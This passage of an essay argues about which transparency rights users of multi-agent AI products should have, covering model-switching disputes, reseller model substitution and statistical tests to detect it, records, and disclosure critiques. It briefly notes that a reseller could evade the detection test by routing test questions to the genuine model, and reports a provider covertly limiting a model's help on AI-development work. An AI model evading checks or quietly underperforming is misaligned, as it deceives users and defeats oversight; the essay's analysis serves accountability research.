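4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

The second step leaves out most AI products. The homeowner could have phoned the subsidy office instead, and Vredenburgh says the right doesn't apply when the stakes are low. A supporter could reply that some private services are also unavoidable in practice, because going without them is too great a burden. That is plausible for a bank or an insurer that uses agents, but much less so for a research tool.

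A critic of the third step could say that people need only evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. Nobody explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with only that score as evidence. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father, and wouldn't know what the score was meant to measure or that they could object to it.

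To limit the burden, Vredenburgh asks only for the general rules behind a decision and the reasons for them, not the details of a particular run. The Australian government, for example, looked for welfare fraud with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the algorithm would calculate an income of $1,000 every fortnight and send a debt notice for benefits the worker had rightly claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such notices without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case.

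General rules are less useful when agents make the decision. The Australian mistake was in the rule, so publishing the rule exposed it. Claim 12 came from one agent misreading one page in one run, and a truthful description of how the product normally works would not reveal that. For agents, the interest in correcting mistakes therefore supports giving users a claim history, which is more than Vredenburgh asks for.

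Other philosophers doubt that there is any general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes.

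An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate when the criteria have to be discovered along the way. For instance, an insurer could make its agents follow a fixed checklist, which would be easy to explain but might miss an unusual cause of damage. Cordasco and Véliz still think people are sometimes owed a full explanation, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

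A claim history avoids part of these objections because it lists the pages the agents opened and the notes they wrote, rather than explaining how a model reached its conclusion. Software can log this without restricting what the agents do. It also gives people less information than an explanation would, so the homeowner would see that search agent 2 left out the year, but not why. Karlan and Kugelberg's point about rarity may also be weaker for agents. If agents make more one-off mistakes than fixed algorithms do, more bad decisions will be detectable only from the history of the run.

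### Knowing who received personal data

People who give an AI system their address or medical history have an interest in knowing where it goes. If the lead agent passes it to another company's agent, users can't tell from the answer. This seems to justify telling them which companies received their data, as EU law often already requires on request.

It does not justify showing users the models, the order of the agents or the full trace. Flanagan warns that tracing agents across services can expose the person using them, such as someone looking for a new contract without telling current clients. A list of companies shown only to the user avoids this risk. It would help the user most before the data is sent, while they can still refuse.

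### Getting the model that was selected

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI's reason was that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

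When the switching began later that month, many paying users were furious. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reported that they could not turn it off and that it wasn't clear when a switch had happened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that ChatGPT switched models one message at a time, only temporarily, and would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that the September announcement had given "acute distress" as its example, whereas Turley's statement covered sensitive and emotional topics in general.

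Some users complained that they weren't getting the model they had chosen, and others mainly that they hadn't been told about the change. In a forum post titled *Complaints about secretly switching models*, one user was willing to accept GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o but claimed "the right to know who I'm talking to", and said the screen still showed the old model's name. Telling people only when they ask doesn't address the second complaint, because someone who hasn't noticed a switch has no reason to ask.

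The case for a right to know the model's name is roughly that people choose and pay for a particular model and can't reliably tell from the answer whether the provider has replaced it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) argues that an undisclosed replacement breaks an implicit contract with the customer, even when the provider means well. The replacement also undermines any product or study that relies on the named model.

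A provider could object that it sells a service, not a fixed model, and that announcing each switch would help people get around its safeguards. Anthropic made the second argument in June 2026. It had deliberately made its new model, Claude Fable 5, less helpful with some work on building advanced language models, without telling users when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the limits visible.

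Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and Anthropic could release it sooner. Secrecy therefore had a benefit, but Anthropic concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that it could manage without that benefit.

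Anthropic's apps now notify users when a safety check causes a switch to another model, and label the response with the model that wrote it, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic charges for the replacement answer at the replacement model's rate. This addresses both of the 2025 complaints without revealing exactly what triggers the check. OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding assistant, Codex. When Codex passes suspected hacking requests to an older model, the switch appears in request logs and, increasingly, in the product itself, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

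The dispute continued in August 2026, when users on OpenAI's forum alleged that ChatGPT was answering with a small model, 5.5 mini, while the label still named the larger one they had selected. In the thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, staff said they had improved the behaviour and that account activity could temporarily limit access to some models, but they declined to give details of the checks. They did not say whether the label had been wrong. A right to know the model's name is of little use if nobody outside the company can check that the label is accurate.

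Companies also switch models for reasons other than safety or cost. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) rerouted some requests because another company's model was returning errors, and said so on its status page. Most customers would probably prefer an answer from a substitute model to no answer, but they might still want to know which answers came from the substitute.

This right is harder to define for a team of agents. Fortune (2025) quotes Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who believed, but couldn't confirm, that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, and that combining the results could introduce contradictions. The homeowner's report was always going to involve several models. If the operator sold it as a research report, the homeowner got what was promised whichever models did the searching. If the operator advertised a particular model, it should say which parts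 that model did.

### Can outsiders detect a substitution?

Companies that resell access to other companies' models can profit by charging for an expensive model and secretly supplying a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer leading models where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They found 17 such services, which were used in 187 academic papers.

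Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 model connections at three of the services. Eleven failed a check that tries to recognise a model from its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a failed check is evidence of a swap but not proof, and they don't extend the result to the 14 services they didn't test. The failure rate is also weak evidence about established companies, which have more to lose from cheating.

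Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, present a cheaper test that needs only the text of the replies:

1. The tester asks a trusted copy of the advertised model to make a simple choice, such as picking a number, letter or colour from a list, and repeats the question many times.
2. The tester asks the reseller's model the same question equally plainly and just as often.
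3. Models have favourites, so the tester compares how often each option came up.
4. After several such questions, the tester combines the results into a single verdict.

For each question j, the test gives a p-value, p_j, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services behaved identically. The combined value, with equal weight for each question, is

T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p_j)), combined p ≈ 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

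If four questions show nothing unusual (p = 0.5) and the fifth shows a striking difference (p = 0.001), T is about 64 and the combined p is about 0.005, so the reseller fails at the usual threshold of 0.05. Averaging the five p-values would give 0.4 and hide the difference. This matters because two models may name the same favourite number but different favourite colours.

A reseller might swap only some requests. If it sends a share q of them to the substitute, the chance of any given reply is

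P(reply) = (1 − q) × P(reply from advertised model) + q × P(reply from substitute)

If the advertised model picks 7 in 60% of its replies and the substitute picks it in 20%, sending a quarter of the requests to the substitute lowers the overall rate to 50%. With enough replies and a list of likely substitutes, the tester can estimate which one was used and what share of the requests it received.

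Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models and report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests. A test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. But a failed test doesn't show why the replies differ. The reseller might have changed the model's instructions or added a search tool. A reseller could also pass the test by recognising its questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

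These tests are useful against resellers but would help the homeowner much less, since the homeowner can't question search agent 2 directly. They also measure how a service behaves over hundreds of requests, so they can't show which model wrote a particular answer. They might have missed the 2025 switches, since a request to pick a colour is unlikely to count as a sensitive conversation. A label backed by a record would cover these cases, which is a reason to require one instead of leaving users to run their own tests.

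### Evidence for blame

Someone harmed by a wrong answer should be able to find out who was responsible. Only a record made on the day of the run can show what the agents did, and the operator has little reason to volunteer a record that counts against it. These are reasons to preserve the record, since a right to see it is useless if the operator has already deleted it.

The same argument does not require the injured person to read the record, since an expert, an auditor or a court could do it. Passi and Singh warn that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents, so that users become "liability sponges" for failures that began elsewhere. Giving the homeowner a full trace could make this worse, since the operator could then say that the homeowner had the chance to spot the mistake. Passi and Singh instead want organisations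 that deploy agents to secure audit rights, access to incident records and independent review.

Governments have a further reason to keep records that others can inspect. Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, in a paper summarised in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. If agents at the subsidy office refused applications, his argument would support opening the record to journalists and legislators as well as the applicant. The argument doesn't apply to a commercial report on grants, because the report doesn't govern anyone.

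### Would anyone read it?

The best-known case against disclosure rules comes from two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* reviews evidence on loans, medical consent, consumer contracts and other areas. It concludes that compulsory disclosure generally fails to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harms the people it is meant to help. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a 2014 post that shares its title with their book, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

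Applied to agents, the argument in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) is that a notice on every answer would become one more thing to click past, while lawmakers would feel they had dealt with the problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider want policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation and what would help. For AI reports, that might mean a duty to check important figures.

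Two replies in The Regulatory Review's series on the book object that its conclusion is too sweeping, because some compulsory disclosures do seem to work. A third reply, also in that journal, accepts that disclosure fails but blames governments for using it instead of regulating companies. On that view, repealing disclosure rules alone would not solve the problem.

Most of the evidence concerns information that companies give to everybody, usually before anything has gone wrong. It is strong evidence against requiring a notice on every answer. It is weaker evidence against a claim history that someone requests because a particular figure looks wrong, since that person already has a reason to read the reply. It hardly applies to the preserved record, which ordinary users never have to read. Vredenburgh also partly concedes the problem, and wants institutions to provide free experts who can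 interpret explanations, as caseworkers do for people claiming benefits.

Reading the agents' steps can also mislead people. In the Microsoft experiments, a clearer display made people more confident when they missed an error. This is a good reason not to show everyone the steps by default, but a weaker reason to refuse them to someone who asks, since companies normally can't withhold evidence just because a customer might misunderstand it.

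### Copying, trade secrets and other people's data

If every customer had a right to the full trace, a rival could become a customer and use the traces to imitate the company's agents, a practice called distillation. Anthropic already guards against this by blocking requests for Claude's verbatim reasoning, but it still lets people ask Claude why it did something.

That division protects the company better than it serves the user, because a user who asks "why did you do that?" gets the agent's own account, the least reliable kind of evidence. A claim history could offer a middle option between raw reasoning and self-reports. It could include the page search agent 2 opened and the note it wrote, but leave out its reasoning and instructions. An operator could also limit bulk requests to stop rivals from collecting thousands of these histories. If a dispute depends on the instructions themselves,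 a court or auditor could read them in confidence.

Other people's privacy is a more serious objection, because it applies to keeping the record as well as showing it to users. The family in search agent 3's news story never agreed to appear in the homeowner's file, and a court may later open that file in an unrelated lawsuit, as happened with ChatGPT's logs. A duty to preserve everything would be hard to defend for the millions of answers that nobody will dispute.

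### Is one answerable company enough?

The homeowner cares more about getting the missing $1,500 than about seeing a diagram of the seven agents. If the law made the company that supplied the report responsible for its mistakes, the homeowner could claim against that company without knowing what happened inside it, much as Air Canada's customer did. The company would also have reason to keep good records, which it would need to prevent further mistakes and recover money from suppliers. This approach resembles Taylor's proposal to judge automated systems by their outcomes, and it would leave the operator to deal with much of the agent chain.

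Compensation works only if there is a company to hold responsible. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, and four had shut down by the time the paper was finished. Customers of such services need to know who runs them before they pay. Compensation also comes too late for someone deciding whether to trust medical advice, and it requires the injured person to notice the mistake and show that it caused a loss.

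Liability and records therefore work best together. A company would have a strong incentive to keep records if it had to show that it took reasonable care and a court could hold missing records against it. Liability alone might not achieve this, because a company that expects its records to reveal mistakes might prefer not to have them.

### A recipe, medical advice and a refused insurance claim

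The case for each of the five rights depends on what is at stake, which varies with the claim and the person as well as the kind of product. Suppose a team of agents writes a recipe for lentil soup, and one of them changes two teaspoons of salt to two tablespoons. The cook will probably notice, and at worst will have to throw out the soup. The arguments above don't justify forcing the operator to keep a record in this case. But if the recipe claims to be free of nuts and the cook's child has a nut allergy, the source of that claim matters a great deal.

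In the second case, a patient asks a health service whether a new painkiller is safe with their other medicines. One agent reads the patient's list, another looks up interactions, and a third writes the reply. The first agent leaves out a blood thinner, so the reply says the painkiller is safe. The patient could catch the mistake if the reply listed the four medicines checked, because they know there should be five. Knowing that three agents took part wouldn't help them. A pharmacist could use the claim history to check the rest of the reply. The service should also tell the patient if it sent the list to another company or switched models partway through. If the advice caused harm, investigators would need the record, but the patient has a good case for having it deleted if nothing went wrong.

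In the third case, a storm damages a roof and the owner's insurer refuses to pay, blaming wear and tear. Four agents read the policy, assessed the photographs, looked up the weather and drafted the refusal. The weather agent looked up a town with a similar name, where there was no storm. The insurer's rule about wear and tear may be fair, so explaining it would not reveal the mistake. The owner needs to see the weather report the agents used. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest here because the decision is important, the owner is entitled to payment if the policy covers the damage, and it is too late to choose another insurer.

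The table shows which rights the arguments seem to support in each case.

| Right | Recipe | Medical advice | Refused claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | If another company gets health data | If another company helped to decide |
| Names | Only if the operator advertised a model | Companies that got the data, and any change of model | Companies for the owner, models for a reviewer |
| Claim history | Only for safety claims | Yes | Yes |
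| Full trace | No | Only for an expert investigating harm | Only for an independent reviewer |
| Preserved record | No | Yes, unless the patient deletes it | Yes, until the time for a challenge has passed |

Across the three cases, the claim history has the broadest support, and the preserved record matters most where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice. None of the cases supports giving users the full trace by default, and the number of agents matters little in any of them.

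### Receipts, requests and duties that rise with the stakes

Several proposals fall between showing nothing and showing everything. One is to give the user a receipt. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends this to organisations that receive requests from people's agents. Before acting, the organisation should check who runs the agent, what the person allowed it to do, and whether the request is within the organisation's own limits, such as a spending cap. It should ask the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. Afterwards it would send the person a receipt, so they can see what an agent did in their name and challenge or undo it.

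Receipts suit actions better than answers. If the lead agent applied for the grant, a receipt from the subsidy office would show the amount the agent had requested to the homeowner, who could then withdraw the application. A receipt for a report could identify the record and the companies involved, but the homeowner can't undo having relied on a wrong figure. Loosemore also admits not knowing whether methods that work for payments will work for benefits, health or housing.

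Disclosure on request spares people information they don't want, and it costs operators less. But people have to suspect something before they ask, as with ChatGPT's model switches, and the homeowner has no reason to suspect a plausible figure like $5,000. Operators should therefore volunteer the few facts that would lead people to ask, such as a change of model or the use of an outside company or an old source, and provide the rest on request.

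A third approach makes the duties stricter as the stakes rise. Vredenburgh finds this pattern in US law. A lender has to give reasons for every refusal, whereas an employer usually has to justify its hiring only when there is evidence of discrimination. As a rule of thumb, regulators look for a group whose hiring rate is 80% or less of the highest group's rate. A regulator could adapt this test to insurers' agents. If an insurer approved 60% of storm claims in one district and 45% in another, the second rate would be 75% of the first. No claimant could discover that gap from their own file, but the regulator could open the preserved records to find out why it exists.

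High stakes are hard to define. Fixed categories such as insurance and health are easy to enforce but miss the claim in the recipe for the child with an allergy. Operators could in principle catch more cases if the decision were left to them, but they would have a reason to rate their own products as harmless. Passi and Singh favour adapting what people see to the subject, the task and the user, which is sensible advice for a designer but too vague for a law. A workable rule might combine fixed categories with a right to see the history of any claim about safety, money or legal entitlement.

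### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disputes are about facts, and better research could settle them. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Subject | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Model switching | How often do providers switch models, and are the answers worse? | Is a hidden switch wrong if the answer is just as good? |
| Explanations | How often would nothing else catch a bad decision? | How much accuracy should people give up for decisions they can contest? |
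| Claim histories | Do people who ask for one find more mistakes? | Should people be able to see one even if it rarely helps them? |
| Copying | How much could a rival learn from sources and steps? | How much secrecy should a company have when it makes decisions about people? |
| Preserved records | How often do disputes need them, and how often do they leak? | Who should bear the privacy risk? |

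Karlan and Kugelberg's disagreement with Vredenburgh is partly factual, because it depends on how often only an explanation would expose a bad decision. An audit of several thousand insurance refusals could produce an estimate. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument also rests largely on evidence, so an experiment showing that people can use claim histories to catch real errors would weaken it.

The 2025 dispute over ChatGPT is different. If OpenAI had shown that the replacement model gave safer and more helpful answers to every message it handled, that would have answered the users who complained of getting an inferior product. The user who was willing to accept GPT-5 but wanted to be told about the switch would still have had a complaint.
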